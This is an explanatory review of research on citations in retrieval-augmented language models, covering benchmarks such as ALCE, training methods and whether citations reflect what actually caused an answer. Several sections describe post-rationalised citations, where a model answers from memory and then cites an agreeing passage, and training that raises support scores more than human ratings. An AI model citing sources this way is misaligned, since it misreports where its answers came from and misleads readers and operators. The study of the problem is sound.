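# Does training language models to cite evidence make their citations causally grounded?

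## What a citation claims and what it means for a source to cause an answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one word or word fragment at a time. By default they draw on what they learned in training, which researchers call parametric memory because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. This memory has gaps and goes out of date, and a model can fill a gap with fluent but made-up text. The common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds passages that match the user's question and the system adds them to the model's input (its context) before the model writes an answer. Many such systems also produce inline citations, markers such as "[1]" that link a statement to one of the passages. Developers can ask for these markers in the prompt or train the model to write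 them.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, the search returns a passage that opens "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and the model answers "Berlin [1]". The passage supports the answer, but a model trained on much of the internet would very likely have written "Berlin" without it. The citation therefore doesn't establish whether the answer came from the passage or only matches it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the cited document's influence on the statement as a critical but unverified assumption.

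### A definition and two tests

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) uses the Berlin example to define a "faithful" citation. The cited document must be among those the model received, support the claim behind the statement, and have causally affected that claim. A citation that meets all three conditions is causally grounded, while one that meets only the first two is a supported citation, which many papers call "correct".

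The phrase "claim behind the statement" matters because models often attach citation markers to fragments. In an answer about penguins, the marker may follow the single word "tallest", which a document can contain without containing the full claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

Support and causation can come apart in either direction, which gives four cases for the Berlin answer:

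| | The passage influenced the answer | The passage had no influence |
|---|---|---|
| **The passage supports the answer** | Causally grounded: the model takes "Berlin" from the passage and cites it | Post-rationalised: the model answers from memory, then cites a passage that agrees |
| **The passage does not support the answer** | Used but not supporting: a passage about Bonn losing its status as capital steers the model towards Berlin, and the model cites it | Simply wrong: the model answers from memory and cites a passage on Berlin's night-life because the word "Berlin" is in it |

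The top row is the problem because the text is the same in both cells, "Berlin [1]". The lower left cell gets less attention but has practical uses. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that misreads a passage and writes something false. A search for sources that support the false statement finds nothing, but a search for its causes finds the misread passage, and a person can then correct the mistake.

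Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is abstract, so they add two more tangible conditions that any faithful citation has to satisfy:

1. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write a different statement or reach the old one by another route, such as a second document or its memory.
2. If someone adds irrelevant documents to the context and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

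The "another route" clause makes the first condition hard to test from outside the model. If the passage is changed to "The capital of Germany is Munich", a model that had relied on it might fall back on memory and still write "Berlin", this time without a citation. A model that had never used the passage could write the same thing. Wallat and colleagues judged that telling the two apart would require a better view of the model's internal process, and left it to later work. They did test the second condition, which needs only inputs and outputs, by planting phrases from a model's answers in other documents. Passing that test is weak evidence, though, because a model could answer everything from memory and still pass by matching each full claim carefully against the passages and never citing an irrelevant document. Failing either condition counts against a citation, but passing both is not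 enough to validate it.

### Reliance and reporting accuracy

A supported citation can lack causal grounding because no passage influenced the answer, or because the marker points to a different passage from the one that did. The first is a failure of reliance, which is the influence of a passage on what the model states. The second is a failure of reporting accuracy, which is how well the marker identifies the passage that had that influence.

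Training could change how accurately a model reports its sources without changing how much it relies on the passages, or the reverse. Suppose the model answers "Berlin" from memory and cites passage 1. Developers might train it to write "Berlin [model memory]" in such cases, a label that Wallat and colleagues propose. The report would then be accurate, but the model still wouldn't rely on the passages. Developers might instead train the model to take its answers from the passages, so that it would answer "Munich" if the passages named Munich, while it still cites whichever passage comes last. It would then rely on the passages much more, but its citations would be no more accurate.

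*OmniTrace* (2026), a study of models that handle text, audio and video, reports measurements that show the second kind of fault. Researchers asked Qwen2.5-Omni to cite a source after each sentence, then hid the cited pieces of the input and compared the effect with that of hiding an equal number of pieces chosen by their own tracing method. On audio, hiding the traced pieces had 3.1 times the effect of hiding the cited ones. On documents the ratio was 1.7, and on video the effects were equal. Some of the cited time spans seem not to come from the recording, since 32 of the 120 audio answers that contained a time span repeated the example span from the instructions. The result was different for another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, where the cited video seconds and quotes mattered more than the traced ones.

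### When removing a source changes nothing

People ordinarily test for a cause by asking what would have happened without it. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory on this idea in 1973. In his theory, an event *e* causally depends on an event *c* if *e* would not have occurred had *c* not occurred (*Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001). Lewis later added a version for chancy events, in which *e* need only have been much less likely without *c*. That version suits language models, which assign a probability to every possible continuation of a text.

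Cohen-Wang and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement. They delete part of the context, a step they call context ablation, and compute how far the probability of the original answer falls:

drop = log p(answer | full context, question) − log p(answer | context without the passage, question)

Suppose a model gives an obscure date a probability of 0.90 with the passage and 0.02 without it. Removing the passage then lowers the natural log of the probability by about 3.8. For "Berlin", the probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.98, a drop of only 0.01 in the log. The model may still have taken "Berlin" from the passage, even though it would have produced the same word from memory, so a small drop doesn't show that the passage played no part.

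Philosophers have long argued over such cases. In overdetermination, several assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, and removing any one of them would not prevent the death. In preemption, one assassin fires and a second holds back only because the first has fired. The first assassin plainly caused the death, although the victim would have died without that shot. Lewis therefore held that dependence is enough for causation but not required, and looked instead for a chain of intermediate events leading from the shot to the death. For a language model, the counterpart would be tracing the computation inside the network. Lewis thought people have no clear judgement about the simultaneous assassins, which is a problem here because "Berlin" may be that sort of case.

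A model's memory is one of the two common spare causes of an answer. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) deliberately made memory and context overlap. They trained three open models further on a set of cybersecurity documents, then asked questions whose context mixed passages from those documents with passages the models had not seen in that training. They scored each passage's influence with four methods, all of which ranked the passages differently before and after the extra training, with agreement at the top of the rankings between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical. Scores from the three methods that use the answer's probability shifted downwards after this training.

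Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell passages the model already knew from passages it did not. The best result was 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. None of the four methods was designed for this, and the researchers had to add their own labelling rule, but they report that on the two smaller models the raw scores did about as badly at any threshold. The scores do badly because a fact the model already knew stays in its weights when the passage is deleted from the context.

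A model can also answer correctly without the cited passage when the same fact appears elsewhere in its input. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long illustrated documents. In 19.5% of the test questions from one benchmark, a needed fact also appeared outside the location that the annotators had marked. They took questions that a model answered correctly with such a copy in its input, then masked first the marked location alone and then every known copy as well. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 86% right with the marked location masked and 31% with all known copies masked, while GPT-6.1 Sol got 94% and 53%. The answers that remained correct could come from memory, guesswork or copies that nobody found. The samples are small, between 25 and 32 questions per model, but the gap is large for all four models.

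Yuan and colleagues therefore distinguish between two tests. Masking one location tests whether that location was necessary, while masking every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on the fact being in the document at all. Neither test can identify which copy the model used, which is what a citation marker is supposed to indicate.

A large drop in the removal test is therefore good evidence that the model relied on the source, but a drop near zero is only weak evidence that it didn't. Experimenters get clearer results by using facts that were not in the model's training data, or passages altered to contradict what it learned in training.

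### Whether support is enough

Showing that a source caused an answer is unnecessary if readers only need the source to support it. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call an attribution corroborative if the source contains the statement word for word, paraphrases it or implies it. They call an attribution contributive if it identifies a source that mattered to the model's output, judged by what would have happened without that source. In their formal definition, the source is removed from the model's training data. In an appendix, they suggest a variant for RAG, in which the source is removed from the context instead. Cohen-Wang and colleagues later developed this variant. The citations that developers train or prompt models to write are corroborative under this scheme.

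Corroboration is a relation between two texts, so the same sources would corroborate a sentence whichever model wrote it. Defenders of support can count this as a merit. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) lists letting users validate a model's output as one of the main purposes of attribution, and measures accuracy by whether the source fully backs the statement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), an influential framework for human raters, likewise treats attribution as verification against a known source, which is necessary but not sufficient for good text.

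Worledge and colleagues list question answering and fact-checking as uses that need only corroboration. If a fact-checker's sources are trustworthy, current and consistent, one source that supports a claim is enough to accept it. Similarly, a historian who already knows the date of a treaty still looks up a reference for the footnote, and people don't consider this dishonest.

One reply is that a citation may add little evidence when the model answered from memory. The model's memory and the cited document are seldom independent, and their agreement would count for more than a copied answer only if they were. The passage may come from Wikipedia, for example, which is also in the training data. Worse, a model that answers first and looks for a passage afterwards selects for agreement. Suppose five retrieved passages give a city's population. Four agree on one figure, and the fifth gives a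 different figure that matches the model's memory. If the model cites the fifth, the citation passes every support check, but the reader learns nothing about the other four. Agreement found this way adds no independent evidence to what the model already remembered.

Another reply is that sources change. Organisations use retrieval largely so that they can edit documents instead of retraining models. A hospital that lowers a recommended dose rewrites its guideline and expects the model's answers to change too, but an answer that comes from the model's memory will still give the old dose. A support score can't reveal this problem before the edit, because the model's memory and the guideline agree and every cited passage supports its answer. After the edit, a support check could catch the mismatch, provided somebody runs one on live answers.

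Wallat and colleagues also argue that unfaithful citations invite misplaced trust. This argument is weaker for now. They have some evidence that misleading explanations can raise users' trust, but they say the effect of misleading citations still needs empirical study.

A cited source that supports the statement is nearly enough for a reader who always opens the source and wants to check that one statement. It is not enough for an operator who wants answers to change as the document collection changes, or for a reader who treats the cited source as a summary of what the search found.

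### How developers teach a model to cite

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simplest method, developers collect example answers that include citations and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more likely. Preference optimisation methods, such as DPO and SimPO, use pairs of answers to the same question, one marked better than the other, and raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A popular variant, GRPO, samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Developers often combine methods. For example, GopherCite, an early citing model, was first trained on answers that people had rated highly and then by reinforcement learning from human preferences.

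None of these methods can detect where an answer came from unless it is designed to. "Berlin [1]" is the same string whether the model took the word from the passage or from memory, so an example answer, a human rater or a reward based only on the finished text can't distinguish the two cases. Some rewards ignore the citation altogether, such as the reward for correct answers used to train the search agents studied in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026).

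Ordinary rewards might still indirectly make a model rely more on the passage. When the model cannot answer from memory, using the passage is the only dependable way to get the right answer, so training that rewards right answers will favour doing so. This incentive disappears when the model already remembers the answer. A developer can add a reward based on what the model writes when the passage is missing, but for a question like "What is the capital of Germany?" there is almost no difference to measure, because the model writes "Berlin" with or without the passage.

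## ALCE and the models trained to cite supporting passages

Researchers who train a model to cite need to measure whether its citations have improved. Most have scored whether the cited passages support the answer, because checking this requires only the finished answer and the passages. The standard behind these scores began as instructions for human raters.

### From human raters to an automatic score

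In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin and colleagues at Google Research proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence *s* is attributable to a source *P* if a generic hearer would agree that "According to P, s". Raters first work out what the sentence means in context. For example, if a chatbot writes "he was 25 years old" about George Harrison, they judge the fuller claim that Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A source that gives his birth date and the album's release date is enough, because the hearer can calculate his age. The definition does not cover how the system produced the sentence.

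Because human rating is slow and expensive, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, the first benchmark to score citations automatically. It has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), QAMPARI (questions whose answer is a list) and ELI5 (how and why questions from Reddit). A system retrieves 100-word passages, writes an answer and cites up to three passages per statement. An entailment model called TRUE then judges the citations in place of a human rater. Let φ(passage, statement) be 1 if TRUE judges that the passage implies the statement, and 0 otherwise.

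Citation recall measures whether the cited passages fully support each statement. For a statement *s* with a set of cited passages *C*:

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(all passages in C joined together, s) = 1; otherwise 0

Citation precision looks for citations that contribute nothing. A citation *c* in *C* counts as irrelevant if it can't support the statement alone and the other citations can manage without it:

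c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

An answer's recall is the average over its statements, and its precision is the average over its citations. Two citations that each support the same statement both count as precise, because human writers often cite more than one source for important claims. Many later papers report citation F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

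Here is an invented answer with four statements and five citations:

| Statement | Cited passages | What the passages contain | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany. | [1] | The same fact | 1 | 1 |
| It became the capital of the reunified country in 1990. | [2] | The same fact | 1 | 1 |
| Parliament moved there from Bonn in 1999. | [3][4] | [3] has the same fact; [4] is about Bonn's university | 1 | 1 for [3], 0 for [4] |
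| The city has 4.5 million inhabitants. | [5] | A different figure | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **3/4** | **3/5** |

To calculate precision, ALCE removes a passage from TRUE's input after the model has finished its answer, then checks whether the remaining passages still support the sentence. This resembles context ablation, but it doesn't show whether the model would have written the sentence without that passage.

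### An answer from memory can score 1.0

If the model corrects the population figure and drops the citation to passage 4, recall and precision are both 1.0. The formulas use only the statements and the cited passages, so the scores would be the same if the model had written all four sentences from memory and then looked for matching passages.

Answers from memory nevertheless did badly in the first ALCE experiments. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer without any passages, then attached the closest match among 100 retrieved passages to each statement. On ASQA these answers were nearly as correct as those written with five passages in view (38.3 against 40.4), and on ELI5 they were more correct (18.6 against 12.0). Their citations were much worse:

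| Citation recall, ChatGPT | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in view | 73.6 | 20.5 | 51.1 |
| From memory, citations matched afterwards | 26.7 | 10.0 | 15.5 |

The researchers read the outputs and found that ChatGPT, which wrote these answers without seeing the passages, often made correct statements that didn't resemble any retrieved passage. A low support score was therefore some indication that the model had answered from memory. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model that can see the passages can still answer from memory and choose statements that a passage happens to support. Training that rewards support could teach a model to do this as easily as it could teach it to base its answers on the passages.

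The entailment model, TRUE, also makes mistakes. It agreed with human annotators on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements, and it cannot recognise partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives the example of a sentence with two facts, where one passage supports both and a second supports only one. ALCE counts the second citation as irrelevant, although a reader would find it reasonable. ALiiCE therefore splits sentences into single claims and scores each one. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes other work that replaces the entailment model with a large language model. These changes improve judgements of support, but the inputs are still only the answer and the cited text.

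Selecting answers by an automatic support score also raises that score more than human ratings. When Gao and colleagues sampled four answers per question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall, recall on ASQA rose from 75.3 to 83.9 as measured by TRUE, but only from 74.7 to 79.3 as rated by humans. Reinforcement learning on a support score optimizes the score much harder, which could widen this gap.

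### What the training examples and rewards contain

Researchers were training models to support their answers with evidence before ALCE. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters, to follow each answer with a word-for-word quote from a web page. Paid raters judged whether sample answers were plausible and whether the quotes supported them, and chose the better of two answers. Fine-tuning used only answers that passed both checks, and reinforcement learning used a reward from a second model that predicted the raters' preferences. Raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on a set of factual questions and 67% on ELI5 questions.

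The format fixes the order in which the model writes, so the probability of an output splits into two factors:

P(answer, quote | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quote | answer, question, documents)

The documents can influence the answer because they are in the context, but the model chooses the quote only after finishing the answer. Menick and colleagues state that their method "makes no attempt to guarantee" that the evidence describes why the model made the claim, and they regard work on that problem as complementary. Their raters judged each answer beside its original quote, without the source being edited or removed.

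Later developers replaced most of the human labour with other models. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, produced 44,600 training examples in four steps:

1. A language model reads a long text and writes a question and an answer.
2. A search using the answer's sentences finds passages of 128 tokens (word fragments) in the text, and the model adds citations to these passages.
3. The model narrows each citation to the sentences that support the statement.
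4. A filter discards examples with too few citations.

A model fine-tuned on this data learns to write citations inline, but the citations it imitates were attached after the answer was finished. The original answer may well have come from the text, but the pipeline selects sentences because they support the answer, whether or not they led to it.

Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark, LongBench-Cite, in which GPT-4o judges whether the cited text supports each statement and gives half credit for partial support. It reports the average length of the cited text so that a model can't do well by citing the whole document. The fine-tuned LongCite-8B scored an average citation F1 of 72.0, against 65.6 for GPT-4o and 19.7 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a standard chat model of the same size. Zhang and colleagues report that this training also led the models to use the context more evenly. That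 would be a change in how the models rely on the document as a whole, not on the cited sentences in particular. LongBench-Cite doesn't delete cited text when scoring citations. SelfCite, a later method that does use deletion, starts from LongCite-8B.

*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used separate rewards for different aspects of a cited answer to select better training outputs. It evaluated the result with ALCE's metrics, which do not alter the sources given to the model. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Front, which uses preference optimisation with cited answers from a GPT model as the better examples and those from a weaker model as the worse ones.

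Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, argue that the citation marker is part of the problem, because models treat "[1]" as a generic symbol only weakly connected to passage 1. They turn each marker into a single token and represent it as the average of the cited document's word representations. Extra loss terms train the model to decide when to cite, choose the matching document, and attend to earlier markers as it continues writing.

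With Llama-3-8B, the best version reached an average citation F1 of 53.2 on ALCE, against 50.3 for Front, a relative gain of 5.8%. Average correctness rose 17.4%, from 20.7 to 24.3. The citation gain was larger over ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, which reached an F1 of only 32.8.

C²-Cite does create a new route from a source into the text, because each marker carries some of the document's content. But the marker comes after the sentence it supports, so this route can influence only what the model writes next. Yu and colleagues tested their design by removing parts of it. Without the document-based markers, for example, citation F1 on ASQA fell from 75.3 to 48.8. They never removed the cited passage, so the full design's higher scores could reflect greater reliance on the passages or simply better matching of passages to sentences.

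*FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to draft an answer, label the errors in its citations, and write a corrected version. A "mismatch" is a citation that doesn't support its sentence, and an "irrelevance" is one unrelated to the question. Two smaller models supply the correct labels for training. Reinforcement learning then rewards accurate labels, good citations and answers, and improvement over the draft.

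The 7-billion-parameter version of FineRef reached a citation F1 of 84.9 on ASQA. The previous best method, CaLF, reached 81.5 with the same base model, and GPT-4 reached 71.9. Different models scored citations during training and in the final evaluation, which makes it less likely that FineRef merely learned to exploit one scoring model's mistakes.

Peng and colleagues define the task as requiring the information in each sentence to come from the cited passages, but their citation reward measures consistency between sentence and passage. When the two don't match, a model can earn the reward by rewriting the sentence to fit the passage, which makes the statement depend on the source, or by finding another passage that fits the sentence, which is post-rationalisation.

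One of their measurements suggests that some of the first kind took place. On ASQA, the share of expected short answers that the model gave rose from 38.6% in the drafts to 43.1% in the corrections. The rise was larger, from 30.3% to 36.5%, when they counted only answers that the retrieved passages contained. The corrections thus moved closer to the content of the passages. The remaining 6.6 points in the corrections were correct answers that the passages did not contain, which presumably came from the model's training. Some of the answers that the passages did contain could also have come from its training.

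Of these methods, only FineRef has reported tests that change the sources. Peng and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen passage with fluent but irrelevant text, and FineRef still outperformed CaLF. However, the replaced passage may not have been cited, and they measured overall scores rather than whether particular statements changed.

### Citations as structured records

Some applications need more detailed citations than a marker at the end of a sentence. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, trained models to check whether a facility complies with regulations. The models output JSON, a format of labelled fields that other software can read. Each constraint, risk or recommendation comes with a document, a segment of that document, and a quote as evidence, so an auditor can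 go straight to the clause.

The training uses preference pairs that differ in one detail. The better answer might give a pressure limit of 70 MPa and the worse one 75 MPa, with every other word the same. The researchers add a term for the evidence to the usual DPO loss:

L_total = L_DPO + 0.5 × L_evid

L_evid = −(1/number of citations) × Σ log p(correct quote | input, correct document, correct segment)

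The added term is small when the model gives the correct quote a high probability, given the right document and segment. This trains the model to reproduce text from a known location. The term does not measure whether the quoted text influenced the constraint.

The evaluation scores citations on evidence F1, which compares them with those chosen by human experts, and evidence consistency, which is the share of quotes that match the source word for word or closely in meaning. Training Qwen2.5-7B raised its evidence F1 from 0.40 to 0.73 and its consistency from 0.35 to 0.68. The share of wrong details fell from 28% to 11%.

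The lower error rate is indirect evidence of reliance, since a model is less likely to have memorized an obscure pressure limit than the capital of Germany. In one question, a facility operated at 75 MPa, and the untrained model gave 75 MPa as the legal limit, apparently copying the number. The trained model gave the standard's actual limit of 70 MPa.

Liu and colleagues also trained a version without the evidence loss term. Its evidence F1 was lower, at 0.66, but its error rate was almost unchanged, at 12%. In this system, training on quotes improved the citations but did little to reduce errors in the details they were supposed to ground. Because the researchers didn't remove the cited segments, the experiment doesn't show whether any given detail came from the segment cited for it.

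### How much text a citation should cover

LongCite and many other systems cite single sentences because readers can check them quickly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this choice has drawbacks in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, using four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. They gave each model the whole document, divided into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and asked for an answer with citations. They compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text, because larger chunks contain more evidence.

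Citation F1 was lowest with the smallest chunks and usually highest with chunks of four to eight sentences, about a paragraph. The best chunk size scored 2% to 97% higher than the smallest available, with a median gain of 40%. For example, when Llama-3.3-70B cited 8 to 15 sentences for a statement, its F1 was 0.37 with single-sentence chunks and 0.67 with eight-sentence chunks.

Part of this could come from the scoring, because a large chunk counts as relevant if any sentence in it is. But lenient scoring of chunks can't explain why recall, which depends on all the cited text together, also peaked below the coarsest size in 15 of 16 comparisons.

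A likely reason is that single sentences lose their context. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give the example of a sentence that says "the reef" became a World Heritage Site in 1981 without naming the reef. Their remedy is to cite even smaller pieces of text rather than larger ones, so the model cites the relevant clause together with an earlier clause that names the Great Barrier Reef. They score these citations by their similarity to ones that people selected, which again doesn't test whether the cited text influenced the model's answer.

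Chunk size can change which model ranks first. For statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, GPT-OSS-120B came last of the four models with two-sentence chunks and first with 16-sentence chunks. A lead of a few points on a citation benchmark may therefore depend on how the benchmark divides its documents.

Answer correctness hardly changed in the same experiment. Moving from the finest chunks to the best size for citations changed each model's overall correctness by between −2.3% and +4.4%. Citation quality can evidently vary a great deal while the answers stay about equally good, as one would expect if choosing a citation were partly separate from working out an answer. The experiment can't establish that separation, because the models wrote answers and citations in a single pass. Wang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a model reasoned over the evidence it cited or attached the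 citation afterwards, and they suggest comparing their results with a system that writes the answer first and assigns citations in a separate step.

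## Citing while writing and citing afterwards

A system can answer from memory and look for sources later. It can also answer with passages in its context and match citations to the finished text, add citations as it writes, or choose the evidence first and write from it. The order determines which passages could have influenced the answer and what information the system had when it chose each citation.

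### Answer first, sources later

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, start from text that a language model has written without any retrieved passages. Their system then works in four steps:

1. A language model writes search queries that cover the claims in the text.
2. Google Search returns five pages per query, and the system keeps the most relevant snippet of up to four sentences.
3. The language model checks whether the snippet and the text agree on the query.
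4. If they disagree, the language model edits the text to match the snippet and changes as little else as possible.

One example in the system's prompts is a text about the nasal cycle, which says that airflow switches between the nostrils every 45 minutes during sleep. The search finds an article that gives about two hours, and the system replaces the figure. The new figure comes from the article, but the unedited text was written before the search, so any citation added to it is post-rationalised by design.

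The final text still depends on the sources in one respect, because RARR would probably have edited another sentence too if the article had contradicted it. Altering the source to contradict that sentence would therefore change the text, whereas deleting the source would leave the original sentence in place.

In *CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025), the model has the passages in its context when it answers. The method splits the answer into factual points wherever the model placed a citation, then replaces each point's citations with the same number of retrieved documents, choosing those most similar to the point. The simplest version measures similarity by counting shared words, and others compare word meanings or use a second language model.

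The two best versions raised the share of correctly cited facts by about 14% for one commercial model, relative to its original citations. For a newer model that already cited well, one of these versions made the citations worse. The tests used only 50 questions.

Before correction, about 80% of the first model's unverifiable facts were in a retrieved document that it hadn't cited. Maheshwari and colleagues describe these as failures to cite the fact's source. But their audit established only that the fact was in some retrieved document, and the model could have remembered it instead. The matching can't distinguish these cases, because it compares finished texts and always returns as many citations as the model wrote, even for sentences written from memory.

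### Markers written inline

When a model writes an inline marker such as "[1]", it has more information than when it cites afterwards, because it can draw on the internal states it computed while writing the sentence. These may carry traces of the passage that influenced it. The marker could therefore identify the true source, but the model could equally select it by comparing the sentence with the passages, as CiteFix does. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti et al., 2024) describes prompted inline citations as "predicted in an unintelligible, post-hoc fashion".

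The same model can still recover those internal states after the answer is finished, because it computes them again when run on the same prompt and answer. A second pass can therefore use the information the model had when it would have written an inline marker, which an outside text matcher cannot access.

Inline citation does not guarantee tighter grounding than post-hoc citation, despite its reputation for being better grounded. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), for example, credits both inline and evidence-first citation with "tighter grounding guarantees" than post-hoc citation. The case for evidence-first citation is better.

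### Evidence first

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, have a model copy out relevant spans from the documents and group them into clusters, one for each planned sentence. The model then writes each sentence according to

p(next sentence | earlier sentences, the cluster of spans for this sentence)

and the cluster becomes the citation. In practice, their prompted version is looser than the formula. The researchers mark the chosen spans inside the documents, so the model, Gemini, still sees the surrounding text. Only in their fine-tuned version does the writing model, which is much smaller, receive the spans alone.

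Human raters compared a prompted version with ALCE-style inline citation. On question answering, they found 94.4% of the prompted version's sentences fully supported, against 87.6% for inline citation. On summaries, inline citation did better, at 89.3% against 79.9%, but its citations covered whole documents and took about twice as long to check. Of 109 sentences the raters judged unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the cited span or in an adjacent one. The model had apparently also used text around the spans.

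*Ground Every Sentence* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents ReClaim, a system that uses two fine-tuned models. The first receives the question and all the passages and copies out sentences as evidence, with its output constrained to sentences that occur in the passages. The second then writes the next claim from the copied sentences and the output so far, without access to the rest of the passages.

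This design restricts the writing model's reliance on other passages, but not on its memory. The model can't take a fact from a passage it never saw, unless an earlier part of the output contains that fact, so the citation is unlikely to point to the wrong passage. But if the evidence is "The city became the capital of the reunified country in 1990", the model can still supply "Berlin" from memory, although the evidence doesn't name the city. A support check might catch that addition, but it wouldn't catch a remembered fact that the evidence also contains.

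Memory can also affect which evidence the system selects. If the selecting model picks the one passage that matches a figure it has memorized, the writing model may take the figure from that passage. The citation is then causally grounded at the writing step, even though the selection depended on memory.

ReClaim's training data were also produced in the opposite order from the one the model learns to write in. Xia and colleagues took existing answers, or had Llama 3.1 405B write new ones, and then had Llama find supporting sentences. They rearranged the results so that each piece of evidence came before its claim.

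### Comparing the orders

Xia and colleagues also report results for all four orders with Llama-3-8B. None of these versions involved training the model to cite, and the evidence-first version used a prompt with three examples. The first number in each cell is the percentage of sentences that the cited text supports, as judged by TRUE, and the second is a score for answer correctness:

| Order | ASQA | ELI5 | ExpertQA |
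|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory, match afterwards | 13.7 / 28.9 | 17.4 / 16.8 | 11.2 / 25.4 |
| Answer from passages, match afterwards | 52.1 / 53.2 | 31.9 / 20.8 | 36.9 / 21.0 |
| Inline markers | 54.7 / 55.2 | 42.8 / 20.5 | 51.4 / 20.2 |
| Evidence first | 77.7 / 50.7 | 78.3 / 17.9 | 79.8 / 12.6 |

The evidence-first method produced the best-supported answers on all three datasets, but they were less correct than answers with inline markers. On ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists, answers from memory were the most correct and the least supported. Answers with inline markers were better supported than those with citations matched afterwards, though only slightly on ASQA.

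Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared inline and post-hoc methods on four datasets, mostly with Llama-3.1-8B. Their "correctness" is the harmonic mean of precision and recall against annotated citations, and "coverage" is the share of annotated citations that appear in the response. Both methods in this table used retrieval:

| Dataset | Correctness, inline | Correctness, post-hoc | Coverage, inline | Coverage, post-hoc |
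|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 32% | 34% | 34% | 62% |
| LongBench-Cite | 17% | 9% | 58% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific citations) | 28% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 77% | 67% | 70% | 75% |

Post-hoc citation had higher coverage on every dataset, while inline citation scored higher for correctness on three of the four. Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc citation for most high-stakes uses and inline citation where precision matters most. They base part of this recommendation on more elaborate systems. On ALCE, for example, a post-hoc system scored 42% for correctness and an inline one scored 21%. Those systems also differ in how they search and prompt, so the gap isn't due only to when they add citations.

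Some of their other results are hard to interpret. Coverage and recall have almost the same definition, yet the post-hoc method in the table has 78% coverage and 9% recall on LongBench-Cite. Post-hoc citation without retrieval scored 88% for correctness on ALCE, far above the 34% with retrieval, but no more than 21% on any other dataset. They also prompted the model in that version to give the answer and its citations in a single response, which makes the method harder to distinguish from citing while writing.

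Human raters in the same study preferred post-hoc citation on average. They found every claim properly supported in 78% of post-hoc responses and 69% of inline ones.

In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B to give a document number and a word-for-word quote after each claim. They tested the models on ASQA, ExpertQA and a biomedical dataset, BioASQ, and scored the overlap between the cited text and annotated evidence.

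Neither citing while writing nor citing afterwards scored best on every dataset. On ASQA, a system that answered first and then searched for evidence had the highest overlap score, 75.1, compared with 58.2 for ReClaim with Qwen and 12.8 for Qwen prompted to quote inline. On BioASQ, ReClaim with Qwen led with 44.0, compared with 16.8 for the answer-first system. On ExpertQA, these two systems scored almost the same.

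Qwen's inline quotes scored poorly in large part because the model copied text inexactly. On ASQA, its score rose from 12.8 to 61.9 when the researchers replaced inexact quotes with the closest text in the document Qwen had named. They call this version post-hoc, although Qwen chose the document while writing.

They also found that 81.8% of the citations on BioASQ pointed to the first two of five documents. Position may have affected what the models read, which markers they wrote, or both, and the scores can't show which.

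Both of these head-to-head studies measured support or agreement with annotators, not whether the cited sources influenced the answer. Saxena and colleagues didn't test whether removing a cited source changed the answer. Yeginbergen and colleagues measured "faithfulness" by the similarity between a claim and its citation, together with ratings of support. The studies therefore can't show whether inline or post-hoc citations better reflect what caused an answer.

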